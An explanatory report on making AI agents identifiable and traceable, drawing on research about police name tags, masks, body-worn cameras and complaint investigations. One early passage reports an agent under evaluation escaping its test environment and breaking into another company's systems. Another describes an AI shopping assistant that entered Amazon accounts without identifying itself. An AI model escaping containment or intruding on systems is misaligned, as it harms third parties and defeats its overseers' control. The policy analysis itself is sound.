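# Identifying and Tracing AI Agents: What Police Identification and Online Anonymity Teach

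## What does it mean for an AI agent to be identifiable?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as browsing, buying or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Governments, standards bodies and researchers have proposed that agents on the web and in public carry lasting identifiers, that each agent be traceable to whoever runs it, and that these operators keep records of what their agents did. We can't tell from the engineering alone whether such rules would reduce harm. The closest evidence on how they would affect behaviour comes from humans, specifically police officers with and without visible names or numbers, and users of websites that changed their rules on anonymity.

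Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to watch competitors' prices. Someone has set its stopping condition wrongly, so it floods another shop's website with orders, filling thousands of baskets to see the final price and then abandoning them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) uses a similar case, a misconfigured price monitor that overwhelms another company's service, to show where the evidence ends up. The shop's engineers can see the network (IP) addresses behind the requests, their timing and content, and any customer account the agent used. They cannot work out from this which company hosts the AI model, or whose account there the agent runs on. The hosting company's logs record the input, output, time and account for each call to the model, but its staff cannot see what the agent then does on the shop's website.

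The shop can block the IP addresses, or revoke the agent's access token (the string a program presents to use a service) if it issued one. Neither step keeps the agent away from other services, as *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out. IP addresses also change, and several people can share one, so a block may well shut out someone uninvolved.

A much more serious case of this kind occurred in 2026, when an agent that OpenAI was evaluating escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its evaluation. According to Chocron and colleagues, the attack was traced to OpenAI only when the two investigations connected, because Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the traffic that OpenAI was the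 company to contact.

The same paper acknowledges that human attackers pose the same difficulty, and that ordinary investigation, using platform records, financial trails and legal process, is good enough for a single incident. Its concern is that there will be too many incidents to investigate this way. It compares this to software vulnerabilities, where reports rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, more than the US agency that analyses them could keep up with. The concern seems reasonable, but it is a forecast, and much of the case for new identification systems depends on it.

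Any agent involves several parties. The *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and controls its instructions and tools. The *user* is the person on whose behalf it acts. The retailer is both operator and user if it built the price monitor itself, but if it rents the monitor from a software firm, the firm is the operator. The *model vendor* hosts the AI model and holds the account used to call it. The *counterparty* is whoever the agent deals with, in this case the shop.

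These roles can be hard to assign, and a US lawsuit has already depended on how they are assigned. The AI company Perplexity offers a browser, Comet, whose assistant can enter a customer's Amazon account and buy things at the customer's direction. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it would not authorise this. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a line of text that describes a program to a website, that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. It complained in part that the assistant entered accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). A district court granted a preliminary injunction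 in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction in August and, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), left that ruling in place in September.

According to the digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, the appeals court thought Perplexity was unlikely to be liable because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. Yet Comet's assistant also depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity could count as its operator if the operator is whoever controls an agent's instructions and tools. Anyone who wanted to name the operator on an identifier for the assistant would have to settle this first. The case also shows why a company might not want its agents to be recognisable, since a shop that can tell agents from people can turn away every agent, including the well-behaved ones.

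### Identifier, credential, attribution and audit trail

Proposals for "agent identity" often merge four things that can exist without one another.

An *identifier* is a label that singles out one agent from others. A *persistent identifier* stays the same over time, so a counterparty can use it to link separate acts to one source. It is hard to say what counts as one agent. Chan and colleagues attach the label to an *instance*, roughly one user's running session with an AI system, because two sessions with the same model can behave quite differently if they have different instructions or if an attacker has hijacked one of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also calls for identifiers at the instance level, so that investigators can tell otherwise identical sub-agents apart.

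*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imagined case in which a home assistant spawns seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection and consults models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI asks who used a defence contractor's network, and some of the agents involved no longer exist. It is not obvious how many AI actors the case involves.

A *credential* is a signed statement that a counterparty can check, for example that an agent may spend up to $50 for a named user. A shop can use it to confirm that the agent is authorized to pay, but it doesn't have to reveal whether the same agent jammed the shop's website last week.

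*Attribution* means linking an observed act to the agent, account and operator responsible for it. An identifier helps only if somebody keeps a register that connects it to a person or company, just as a licence plate leads a witness to a car's owner only through the vehicle registry. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the same comparison in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* and stress that linking an agent to a legal identity does not require publishing that identity. Attribution can also work without an identifier. Chocron and colleagues propose planting distinctive content where the agent will read it, then having the model vendor search its logs for that content.

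An *audit trail* is a time-ordered record of what an agent did and under whose authority. Even if the price monitor's operator kept a flawless one, the shop would not know whom to ask for it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore lists logging and persistent identifiers as separate controls. The identifiers let investigators link logged actions to a particular agent.

### Durability and connectedness

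In *Anonymity, Pseudonymity and Deliberation*, which discusses comment sections on news websites, the political theorist Moore divides anonymity into dimensions, whereas people tend to discuss it as a choice between real names and concealment. *Durability* is how hard it is to acquire or change an identity. *Connectedness* is how far an identity links what someone does in one setting to other settings, and ultimately to a legal name.

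Easy anonymity is low on both, because a commenter with a bad reputation can drop the account and open another. A real name is high on both. A *durable pseudonym* falls between them. It is a persistent identifier that does not publicly reveal the holder's legal name. Regular forum readers can hold "Publius" to what Publius wrote last month without knowing who Publius is. Software also makes possible the *pairwise pseudonym*, which stays the same for each counterparty but differs between them, so that two shops cannot combine their records.

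| Form of identity | Durability | Connectedness | What it could look like for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy anonymity | Low | Low | A fresh account for every task |
| Pairwise pseudonym | High with each counterparty | Very low | A different lasting number for each shop |
| Single durable pseudonym | High | Partial: acts link across sites, the legal name stays hidden | One lasting number for all shops |
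| Real name | High | High | The operator's registered company name |

Moore mentions a third dimension, *traceability*, but sets it aside. A pseudonym is traceable if an observer such as a security service can link it to a real person, even though other participants cannot. Traceability may be a side issue for comment sections, but it is one of the main issues for agents, because a shop with a jammed website wants somebody to be able to reach the operator and has little interest in the operator's name. The dimensions can vary separately. As Moore notes, a platform can hold a user's identity, hide it from other users and reveal it only to the relevant authorities. Similarly, an agent could have a durable identity that a court, but not a shop, can connect to a name.

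### Where the demand comes from

Much of the policy discussion goes back to the 2024 paper by Chan, Kolt and colleagues. They compared an agent's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which links to the aircraft's incident and maintenance history, and to the serial numbers that make product recalls possible. They recommended limited experiments, mainly where AI systems move money or contact people, and thought services should stay open to systems without an ID.

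Two years later the demand is much stronger. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes "no anonymous agents" as a baseline requirement in the identity industry, where leading vendors register every agent and tie it to a verified person or organisation. The paper disputes the underlying assumption that accountability requires agents to be identifiable.

Researchers, AI companies and government bodies met in Singapore in May 2026 and produced a consensus. The accompanying guidance on agents includes traceable identity as one of ten principles. Under this principle, each agent should have a unique, verifiable identifier and credentials that are narrow in scope, expire, and cannot be transferred to another agent. These measures are meant to let counterparties check what they are dealing with, to allow acts to be attributed afterwards, and to let someone step in when a system malfunctions.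 Keeping audit trails is a separate principle.

In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, made a similar demand, calling for "a common identity system" that would cover AI agents as well as people and devices. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) described the requirement as a digital birth certificate. No unified system existed across agencies, and Cossa's office planned to begin pilots that autumn. His problem differs from the shop's because he was talking about agents on the government's own networks, where the pressing question is what each agent may read and do. A system that handles this well might not help a stranger on the open web.

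### Why police officers are a useful comparison

Police officers exercise power delegated to them, and they do so in public, often over people who did not choose the encounter. Officers are hard to tell apart in uniform, and harder still in a helmet or mask, just as copies of an AI agent are hard to tell apart for the websites they visit. Officers also answer to an organisation that gives them instructions, keeps their records and can remove them from duty.

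Policing has all four of the things that proposals for identifying AI agents merge. An officer's shoulder number is an identifier, and a warrant card is a credential. Camera footage and duty logs are an audit trail, and an investigator who works out which officer in a line of thirty swung a baton is doing attribution. Even if every officer at a demonstration wears a number, it may be impossible to establish who did what.

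The comparison with police officers has a weakness, because an officer has one body and one career and cannot escape a bad record by starting again as a copy. A website where a user can open a new account in a minute is a better parallel for identities that are easy to replace.

### Four routes from identification to less harm

Identification could reduce harm by deterring the actor, helping investigators, excluding repeat offenders, or putting pressure on the organisation responsible. A rule that does one of these things may not do the others.

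Most people think of police name tags as a deterrent, since an officer who expects a complaint may hold back. Psychologists have also hypothesized that people who feel anonymous, especially in a group, lose some of their self-restraint, an effect called *deindividuation*. With AI agents, it is less clear who the actor is. Operators and users can fear consequences in the ordinary way. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think the law could also deter the agent, whether or not it is conscious, because a competent agent will refrain from an act if the sanction would set back its goal. This requires what they call "thick" identity, the sorting of AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, since otherwise the penalty falls on some other AI. Their argument is theoretical and assumes that the agent can foresee the sanction and take it into account when planning.

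Identification can help investigators even when it deters nobody. They need attribution and usually an audit trail, but the public need not see the identifier. Chan, Kolt and colleagues imagine a user whose agent creates sub-agents to make scam calls. Each sub-agent has an ID that links back to its parent, so the police can trace one call to the person behind all of them. The researchers admit that tracing IP addresses might also identify that person, but more slowly.

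To exclude a repeat offender, the shop needs to recognise the same agent or operator as last week, even if it doesn't know anyone's name, so the important property is durability. If operators can freely get new identities, a ban lasts only until they request another one. Services could also warn one another about a bad agent, but only if they can recognise it under a common label, which means giving up some of the separation that pairwise pseudonyms provide.

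Putting pressure on the organisation that runs an agent requires the least of the agent itself. An operator that expects to receive the complaints and bills has a reason to fix the stopping condition, regardless of what the agent responds to, and nobody has to establish which of seventeen copies sent the requests. This requires only what Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity, a link between each action and a human principal, which they compare to the rules that make banks verify their customers. They doubt that this will be enough. They argue that as agents run for longer with less supervision, the people who answer for them will control less of what they do, and holding those people liable will prevent less of the harm.

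## Do name tags, masks and cameras change how police officers behave?

Researchers have barely tested the common belief that police officers behave better when the public can recognise them. There seems to be no controlled study, in Germany or elsewhere, of how name tags or numbers affect police conduct. The evidence consists of psychology experiments on anonymity, a few administrative reports, surveys of officers and the public, and a fairly large number of randomised trials of body-worn cameras. The camera trials are by far the strongest evidence, but their results do not apply directly to a number on a helmet, because a camera records what happened as well as who was there.

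### Does anonymity loosen restraint?

The psychologists Festinger, Pepitone and Newcomb introduced the term deindividuation in 1952 to describe people who act as if "submerged in the group". They had groups of students discuss their feelings about their parents. Members of the more hostile groups later made more mistakes about who had said what, but this was only a correlation. *Deindividuation* (Vilanova, Beria and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiments that followed, including the best known, which Philip Zimbardo published in 1969.

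Zimbardo put young women in groups of four and had them give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks, while they watched her through a one-way mirror. In half the groups, the women wore masks and lab coats, sat in poor light and never heard their names. In the other half, they wore large name tags, and the experimenters addressed them by name. In *A Situationist Perspective on the Psychology of Evil* (2004), Zimbardo reports that the anonymous women gave twice as much shock as the others. Only the identifiable women adjusted their shocks to their impression of the stranger.

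Zimbardo gave the anonymous women numbers in place of their names, but several European police forces give riot officers numbers to make them identifiable. Nobody could use the laboratory numbers to hold a participant to account, because the experimenters had said they would not know who gave which shock.

A second experiment, with Belgian soldiers, had the opposite result. The soldiers in hoods gave the shortest shocks and the identifiable soldiers the longest. Zimbardo's explanation was that the hooded soldiers sat alone in cubicles and felt tense and self-conscious, while the identifiable ones felt much as they did in ordinary service. He may be right, but he came up with this explanation after seeing the result. The result also makes it harder to apply the theory to the police, since soldiers are probably more like riot officers than female students are.

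*Effects of Deindividuation Variables on Stealing Among Halloween Trick-or-Treaters* (Diener, Beaman and colleagues, 1976) describes a larger study, conducted outside the laboratory, of 1,352 children who called at 27 homes in Seattle. A woman told each child to take one candy and then left the room, which also held a bowl of coins. A hidden observer recorded what the children took. At some homes the woman first asked for each child's name and address and repeated them aloud, while at others the costumed children stayed anonymous. In some groups she also announced that the smallest child would be responsible for any missing candy. The researchers excluded children who came with parents or in large crowds, which left 1,039.

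| Situation | Children | Share who took extra candy or money |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, identified | 40 | 7.5% |
| Alone, anonymous | 42 | 21.4% |
| Group, all identified | 384 | 20.8% |
| Group, all anonymous | 297 | 57.2% |
| Group with one child responsible, all identified | 57 | 10.5% |
| Group with one child responsible, only that child identified | 139 | 27.3% |
| Group with one child responsible, all anonymous | 80 | 80.0% |

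Among children in groups, 57% stole when they were anonymous, compared with 21% when they were not. Among lone children, stealing rose from 3 of 40 to 9 of 42 with anonymity. That increase was not statistically significant, but the numbers are too small to tell us much about lone children. The significance tests for the groups overstate the strength of the evidence because they treat every child as a separate case. The researchers assigned homes, not children, to the conditions, and children copied one another. In 83% of the anonymous groups whose first child stole, at least one other child did too. Even so, the gap between 21% and 57% is hard to attribute to chance.

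It is less clear that the children lost their self-restraint, as deindividuation theory holds. A householder who knows a child's name and address can telephone the parents, and Diener and colleagues accept that anonymity may work partly by reducing the fear of getting caught. The results on responsibility fit this simpler account fairly well. Making one child responsible went with less stealing when the woman knew who that child was, but with the highest rate of all when she knew nobody's name, perhaps because the children could see that even the responsible child could not be traced. The researchers say the theory had not predicted the low rate in the identified groups.

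Evidence from real violence is harder to interpret. *Deindividuation, anonymity and violence* (Silke, 2003) examined 500 violent attacks in Northern Ireland, including 206 in which the offenders wore disguises. Disguised offenders caused more serious injuries, attacked more people at the scene, committed more vandalism and were more likely to threaten their victims afterwards. Silke discussed this in terms of deindividuation. But someone who sets out to injure a neighbour badly has more reason to bring a disguise than someone who gets into a fight, and the study could not separate the effect of disguise from that of planning.

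The theory lost further support in 1998, when Tom Postmes and Russell Spears pooled 60 studies in *Deindividuation and antinormative behavior*. They found that anonymity only weakly influenced whether people broke general social norms. People in conditions that were supposed to cause deindividuation tended to follow the norms of the situation.

This result supported a rival account, the *social identity model of deindividuation effects*, which holds that people who cannot see one another as individuals think of themselves more as group members and so follow the group's existing norms more closely. Postmes, Spears and colleagues (2001), in *Social Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication*, tested this on groups that communicated by computer, priming some to value efficiency and others to value helping people. Only the anonymous groups then solved their task in the way they had been primed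 to. An article on Halloween in The Conversation concludes that worried parents might dress a child as a superhero rather than a villain.

If the rival account is correct, masks would do little harm in police units whose members disapprove of rough handling, but much harm in units whose members expect it. A study averaging many units could then find no effect even though masks mattered in some.

Both theories are also difficult to apply to the police because participants in these experiments were often anonymous to one another as well as to outsiders. A helmet hides an officer from the crowd, but colleagues in the same unit mostly still know who is who. A name tag changes only what outsiders can learn. The Halloween study comes closest to this situation, since a stranger asked for names that friends already knew.

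### Name tags and numbers

The German state of Brandenburg has required its police officers to wear name tags since January 2013. Officers in riot units wear a five-digit number instead, so that people can report it without learning the officer's name.

In its 2015 report on the rule, Brandenburg's interior ministry found no assaults on officers related to the tags and no rise in unjustified complaints, both of which opponents had feared. It also found no case that investigators could have solved only because of the tags. The report had no control group and did not measure misconduct, so we can't tell from it whether officers became more careful after January 2013.

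Reports from other German states are similar but less detailed. A question in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, cites a survey of state interior ministries by the news site ZEIT ONLINE. The ministries reported no unusual incidents after officers began wearing identification, and no striking change in complaints. These are the impressions of the ministries that run the police, and they again concern harm to officers much more than harm by officers.

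By May 2018, nine of Germany's 16 states had introduced an identification duty for police officers, and one of them, North Rhine-Westphalia, had abolished it again at the end of 2017, according to the German parliament's research service in *Kennzeichnungspflicht von Polizeibeamtinnen und -beamten in den Mitgliedstaaten der Europäischen Union* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2018). A good study could compare injuries to demonstrators, or upheld complaints, before and after each change, using the states that changed nothing as a control group, but nobody appears to have published one. *Die Kennzeichnungspflicht geschlossener Polizeieinheiten* (2016) follows the spread of the rule from state to state, but it is about the political parties' positions.

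The research service also found that most EU countries required officers to wear a name or a number. Most of those chose numbers, because a number identifies an officer while leaving some anonymity. Exemptions often covered the situations in which people complain of anonymous violence. Slovakia and Romania exempted officers deployed as a unit, for instance at demonstrations, while Estonia, Lithuania, Spain and the Czech Republic did not. Swedish officers, by contrast, had no general duty to identify themselves, but their helmets carried a combination of letters and digits at demonstrations.

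The research service described 21 countries, and for more than half of them it had no information on whether identification had led to false accusations or assaults. Spain had a few isolated cases. The survey did not cover whether officers used less force, and quite possibly no government had collected those figures.

Even if a government had counted complaints, the count would be hard to interpret. Name tags make it easier to complain because people can identify the officer, so the number of complaints might stay the same while officers' behavior improved. A count of injuries, or of force seen on independent video, would be a better measure.

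The most direct evidence on how officers might respond to name tags comes from Taiwan, where the government was planning to have names sewn onto police uniforms. Hsieh and Hsieh (2010), in *Dangerous Work and Name Disclosure*, surveyed 337 front-line officers, asking them to assume that the policy was in force. The officers expected to pay more attention to being friendly towards the public, but also expected more work stress and a greater risk of revenge. They reported less intrinsic motivation for the job and saw the policy as disclosing personal information. Their satisfaction with their pay did not differ significantly.

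The increase in friendliness, which supporters of name tags would hope for, is officers' prediction about their own behavior. They may have known what answer the government wanted, or may have wanted to show how much the policy would burden them. Much of the burden seems to come from displaying a name and fearing that somebody will find the officer at home. An identification number might avoid some of this, though the survey did not compare names with numbers.

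### What the public expects of masked officers

The debate over masks became urgent in the United States in 2025 and 2026, when Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents often covered their faces during arrests. *Accountability and Oversight of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE)* (Wong, 2026) reports three survey experiments on masks, cameras and visible identification.

The experiments on masks and cameras used a national sample of 1,059 adults, interviewed in early February 2026. Wong used ChatGPT to generate pairs of pictures of an ICE agent that were identical except that the agent wore a mask in one of them. Respondents saw each pair side by side. When the agent was holding an assault rifle, 85% said the masked agent was more likely to abuse power, and 86% said the mask made them more afraid of police violence. Some 72% thought the unmasked agent was more likely to be held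 accountable for an abuse. When the agent was pictured in a car park, 91% said they would rather ask the unmasked agent for help if they were the victim of a crime.

Wong gave respondents written profiles of two ICE agents with the same length of service and the same equipment, except that one also had a body-worn camera. When asked which agent was more likely to be violent towards them, 88% chose the one without the camera.

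The third experiment, in December 2025, surveyed a separate sample of 1,296 Californians about plain-clothes officers who show no name, number or agency. 60% agreed that such officers are more likely to abuse their power, and 68% agreed that they are harder to report if they break the law. About half the sample had first watched a news clip of plain-clothes ICE agents arresting a shop worker. Agreement with the statement about abuse of power was 10.8% higher in that half, a statistically significant difference.

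Wong presents these findings as evidence of "public safety benefits", but they only show what people expect. None of the experiments observed an officer, so they cannot show that a mask makes an agent more violent or that removing it would make the agent less violent. The method probably also exaggerates how much masks affect people's opinions. Respondents who see two pictures that differ only in a mask can easily guess what the researcher is interested in, and they have to choose between the pictures even if the difference seems slight. Showing each person one picture and comparing the ratings between groups would have been a harder test. The Californian questions have a different weakness, because all the statements ran in the same direction and some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey.

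The expectations could still affect conduct indirectly. In the national sample, 85% said they would sooner obey the unmasked agent. If people hesitate or run when a masked man shouts at them, partly because they doubt he is a police officer, some encounters that would have ended quietly may turn violent. That is plausible, but survey answers about pictures are weak evidence for it.

### Body-worn cameras

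In studies of cameras, researchers have measured what officers did. The first randomised trial took place in Rialto, California, which had 54 front-line officers. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland's *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (2014) describes the trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 489 shifts to cameras and 499 to no cameras over twelve months. On camera shifts, officers were supposed to record nearly every encounter with the public, and they told people that they were recording.

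Officers used force in 8 incidents on shifts with cameras and in 17 on shifts without them. "Force" here meant anything beyond a basic hold, such as pepper spray, a baton, a Taser, a dog bite or a gun. The trial became famous for this result, that the rate of force was about twice as high without cameras. But with only 25 incidents, the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.91 to 4.78, so the data are compatible with nearly five times as much force without cameras and also with slightly less. Still, the difference was statistically significant in a second calculation, which used the number of encounters.

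The comparison with earlier years looks more dramatic, and it has caused a good deal of confusion:

| | 2009–10 | 2010–11 | 2011–12 | Trial year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents of force | 70 | 65 | 67 | 25 |
| Complaints | 36 | 51 | 24 | 3 |

Complaints fell from 24 to 3, but the random assignment can't show why, since two of the three complaints came from shifts with cameras and one from shifts without. Complaints had also more than halved in the year before the trial, without any cameras. The fall in force is more striking because force had been so steady, but it happened on the shifts without cameras too. There were 17 incidents on those shifts, compared with about 33 if force had continued at its old rate.

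Ariel and colleagues think the cameras caused this as well. The same officers worked both kinds of shift, and may have carried habits from one into the other. If so, the trial understates the effect, because the cameras also partly influenced the control shifts. But another change in the department that year could have produced the same pattern. The trial also relied on officers' written reports to measure force. An officer who knows that a video exists may report incidents that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, which would hide part of a real reduction.

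A later trial used a design that can separate these explanations. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras*, a collection of programme ratings by the US Department of Justice, reports that officers with cameras had significantly fewer complaints and reports of force than colleagues without them. Officers without cameras in the same districts also had fewer complaints than officers in districts where nobody wore one. This is reasonable evidence that the effect can spread between officers. But the same collection rates Milwaukee's camera programme as ineffective.

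The most discouraging result came from a trial in Washington, DC, that Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock published in 2019. The police department randomly assigned more than 2,000 officers to wear cameras or not, and the researchers found no detectable difference in use of force or complaints. A trial that large would very probably have detected an effect like the apparent halving in Rialto. Some spillover is possible here too, because officers with and without cameras attended the same incidents, but it would have to be nearly complete to hide a large effect.

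Results may differ partly because officers in some places can decide when to record. In 2016, Ariel and colleagues examined this using data from ten trials, which on average showed no effect on force. Compared with shifts without cameras, force was 37% lower where officers followed the protocol and kept the camera running, and 71% higher where they chose when to record.

These two numbers should be read cautiously, because the researchers randomised the cameras but not officers' use of discretion. Officers may have departed from the protocol in the places or periods where the work was most violent. The finding still makes sense, though. An officer who expects to misbehave has much less to fear from a camera that can be left off, and switching one on in the middle of an argument may make the argument worse.

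Reviews find stronger evidence that cameras reduce complaints than that they reduce force. The National Policing Institute (2019) summarises a review by Lum and colleagues, in which 22 studies suggested that cameras reduce complaints, while the 16 studies of force were fairly evenly split. An updated review by Lum and others in 2020, covering 30 studies, again found no consistent effect on force. These results don't rule out a moderate reduction, because force is rare and a small trial can easily miss one, as Rialto's wide interval shows. But if cameras generally halved the use of force, the larger trials should have detected it by now.

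The reduction in complaints is more consistent but harder to interpret. The institute cites Arlington, Texas, where officers trained to use cameras had 38% fewer complaints than in the same months of the year before. Officers may have behaved better, but citizens may also have decided not to make false or exaggerated complaints when there was a video, or dropped justified ones after a supervisor showed them the footage. Use of force doesn't fall as reliably as complaints do, which suggests that officers aren't behaving much better.

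### How much deterrence is there?

Ariel and colleagues explain the Rialto result by deterrence theory, the idea that people break rules less often when they think they are certain to be caught. Name tags and cameras raise that certainty in different ways. A name tag helps only if somebody sees the misconduct, reads the tag and is willing to report the officer. A camera also records the event, which may settle a dispute when the officer and a citizen disagree about what happened. Neither affects whether the department disciplines the officer.

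One would therefore expect name tags alone to deter less than cameras do, other things being equal. Since cameras have had mixed effects on force, a large effect from name tags would be surprising. This inference from a different technology could be wrong. Officers wear a tag all the time and cannot switch it off, and the Taiwanese officers, at least, expected it to put pressure on them. A department that already punishes misconduct might also benefit more from tags than an average department does from cameras. No trial has varied both the punishment and the means of identification, so any estimate of how much each contributes is a guess.

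It is also unclear whether the cameras deterred officers or citizens. Rialto's officers told people they were being filmed, so citizens may have calmed down first and given officers less reason to use force. The distinction hardly matters to a city that wants less violence, but it matters a good deal when applying the result to other measures, such as numbers on uniforms. An officer wearing a number knows that somebody may be keeping track, but the number gives citizens no reason to behave differently.

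Finally, a camera might change behaviour even if officers aren't thinking about punishment. Vilanova and colleagues describe an experiment by Diener and Wallbom (1976) in which students, who did not know that anyone was watching, took a timed test alone and could cheat by working past the limit. Of those who faced a mirror and heard a recording of their own voice, 7% cheated, compared with 71% of those who did not see themselves and heard strangers' voices. The psychologists Prentice-Dunn and Rogers later argued that people who break a rule because nobody will hold them responsible have weighed the consequences, and that only people who have stopped attending to their own thoughts and standards are deindividuated.

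If officers behave differently because they might be disciplined, cameras and identification numbers will work only as well as the disciplinary system behind them. If they do so because a camera makes them more aware of their own behavior, it could help even when no one looks at the footage, though the effect may fade as officers get used to the camera. The camera trials did not separate these two explanations.

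## Does identification help to establish who did what, and to act on it?

Even if a number on a uniform doesn't change how officers behave, it may help investigators find out afterwards who did what. There is better evidence for this than for deterrence, mostly from court files and complaint statistics. The same evidence shows how often cases fail for reasons other than a failure to identify the officer, such as a lack of proof or a police department that declines to punish anyone.

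### Helmets without numbers

In December 2007, police in Munich sent 227 officers to a football match because they expected rival supporters to clash. The riot officers wore dark uniforms and helmets with visors. Each helmet had a squad number on the back, but the officers had no name tags or personal numbers. After the match, a supporter named Ingo Hentschel said that an officer had hit him on the head with a truncheon, and a doctor certified a bleeding cut behind his ear that night. Another supporter, Matthias Stark, said that an officer had pepper-sprayed him in the face at close range, and that he had then taken a blow to the arm. Both men could tell that their attackers were police officers, but could not identify which ones.

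The European Court of Human Rights described the investigation that followed in *Case of Hentschel and Stark v. Germany* (2017). The Munich prosecutor closed the case in September 2008. He had found evidence that some officers used truncheons disproportionately, including against women and children, but he could not link any particular blow to a particular officer. He reopened the case after the two men appealed. Investigators interviewed about forty people, but they never interviewed the ordinary members of the three squads from which the attackers seemed to have come, perhaps two or three dozen officers. The riot units had filmed the operation, but their own video officers chose which excerpts to keep, and the full recordings had been deleted by the time the men asked for them. The prosecutor closed the case again in August 2009.

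The men then asked a Munich court to force a prosecution. The judges refused because such an application has to name an accused and is not meant for finding one. So the men could not use it to get the better investigation they needed to name an officer.

The European court found that Germany had failed in its duty to investigate, and it awarded each man €2,000. A state must investigate credible claims of police violence in a way that could lead to those responsible being identified and punished, although the investigation need not succeed. The court found no violation of the ban on torture and degrading treatment itself, because it could not establish beyond reasonable doubt that police officers had caused the injuries.

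The judges repeated a principle from earlier cases that a state deploying masked officers should make them display something distinctive, such as a warrant number. The officers stay anonymous to the public, but investigators can identify and question them if somebody challenges the operation. The court warned that if victims and witnesses cannot identify anyone, some officers may enjoy "virtual impunity".

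However, the court did not think the missing numbers were enough to make the investigation ineffective. In the earlier cases, one of the masked officers had clearly caused the harm, whereas in Munich even that was in doubt. The missing numbers meant that the authorities had to try harder to find out what happened by other means. They could have secured the original footage and had an independent unit study it, questioned more squad members, or looked for the paramedic who reportedly treated Hentschel at the stadium. The court found a violation because the authorities had not done enough of this to make up for the missing numbers.

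It is uncertain how much a personal number would have helped these two men. Hentschel's wound was behind his ear and Stark said he had pepper spray in his face, so neither could easily have read several digits. A bystander or someone reviewing the film might have read them, but none of the people interviewed had seen the alleged attacks, and only excerpts of the film survived.

The squad numbers narrowed the search from 227 officers to a few squads, but then nobody questioned the officers in them. An identifier that named only an AI agent's operator would have a similar limit. It might be enough to bill the operator, but somebody would still have to find out which of the operator's agents had gone wrong, and the operator might be the only one with the records.

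One of the judges, Lәtif Hüseynov, thought his colleagues had been too lenient about who ran the investigation. A division of the Munich police ran it, under the same chief as the riot officers. The majority accepted this because the investigator was not a direct colleague of the suspects. Hüseynov's objection would apply equally to officers with identification numbers, since the police also hold the list that connects each number to a name.

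### How often is the officer never identified?

The Munich case might be unusual, but other people have reported similar problems. Researchers based in Frankfurt surveyed more than 3,300 people who said that German police had used excessive force against them. Only 14% reported that there had been criminal proceedings. Some respondents said they hadn't reported an incident because the officers were unidentified, and some said prosecutors had dropped a case for that reason.

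Respondents chose to take part and judged for themselves whether the force was excessive, so we cannot use the survey to estimate how common excessive force is, or what share of all cases fail because nobody can identify the officer. But it suggests that official statistics understate the problem, because someone who could not read the officer's number may decide that a complaint is pointless, and the case is then never recorded.

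New York has more systematic figures from its Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB), whose civilian investigators examine complaints against the police. According to the CCRB (2025), investigators could not identify 21% of the accused officers in fully investigated cases in the ten years before officers began wearing cameras, compared with 12% in 2024. Over the same period, the share of complaints that ended as "unable to determine", because there was too little evidence to decide whether misconduct had occurred, fell from 52% to 22%.

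New York police officers have shield numbers, and people can complain if an officer refuses to give one. Even so, about a fifth of accused officers went unidentified before the cameras were introduced. Giving every officer a number is not enough if people cannot see it, forget it or get no answer when they ask for it.

The results improved again in 2025. Of 2,073 full investigations, 364 (18%) ended as "unable to determine", according to the CCRB's *Executive Director's Monthly Report* (2026). Another 80 (4%) ended as "officer unidentified", down from 6% in 2024. This 4% is a share of full investigations, so it is not comparable with the 12% above, which is a share of officers. The CCRB's *Annual Report 2025* explains that a complaint ends as "officer unidentified" only if investigators could not identify any of the officers in it, so a complaint with one known and two unknown officers is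 not included.

A complaint can contain several allegations, and the board decides each one separately. The outcomes for 2025 differ a good deal by type:

| Outcome of fully investigated allegations, 2025 | Force | Abuse of authority | Discourtesy | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer unidentified | 2% | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| Unable to determine | 11% | 17% | 20% | 33% |
| Did not happen as described | 25% | 18% | 23% | 28% |
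| Happened, but within police guidelines | 56% | 33% | 24% | 2% |
| Misconduct found | 6% | 27% | 25% | 25% |
| Number of allegations | 3,899 | 9,361 | 1,364 | 303 |

Investigators in New York failed to identify the officer in only 2% of force allegations. More than half of all force allegations ended with a finding that the officer had used force but was allowed to. Better identification could therefore now change few outcomes in force complaints, at least among those that get a full investigation. Officers accused of insults are harder to identify, perhaps because insults leave no injury or arrest record.

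### Knowing the officer without knowing what happened

Two cases from the 2025 annual report show the difference between identifying an officer and proving what the officer did. In one, a man said three officers got out of an unmarked car, pushed him against a wall and searched him. He asked for their badge numbers but got none, and he could not describe the officers. Investigators found a police vehicle that had been nearby and interviewed the six officers assigned to that detail, but none matched his account. The board closed the case as "officer unidentified".

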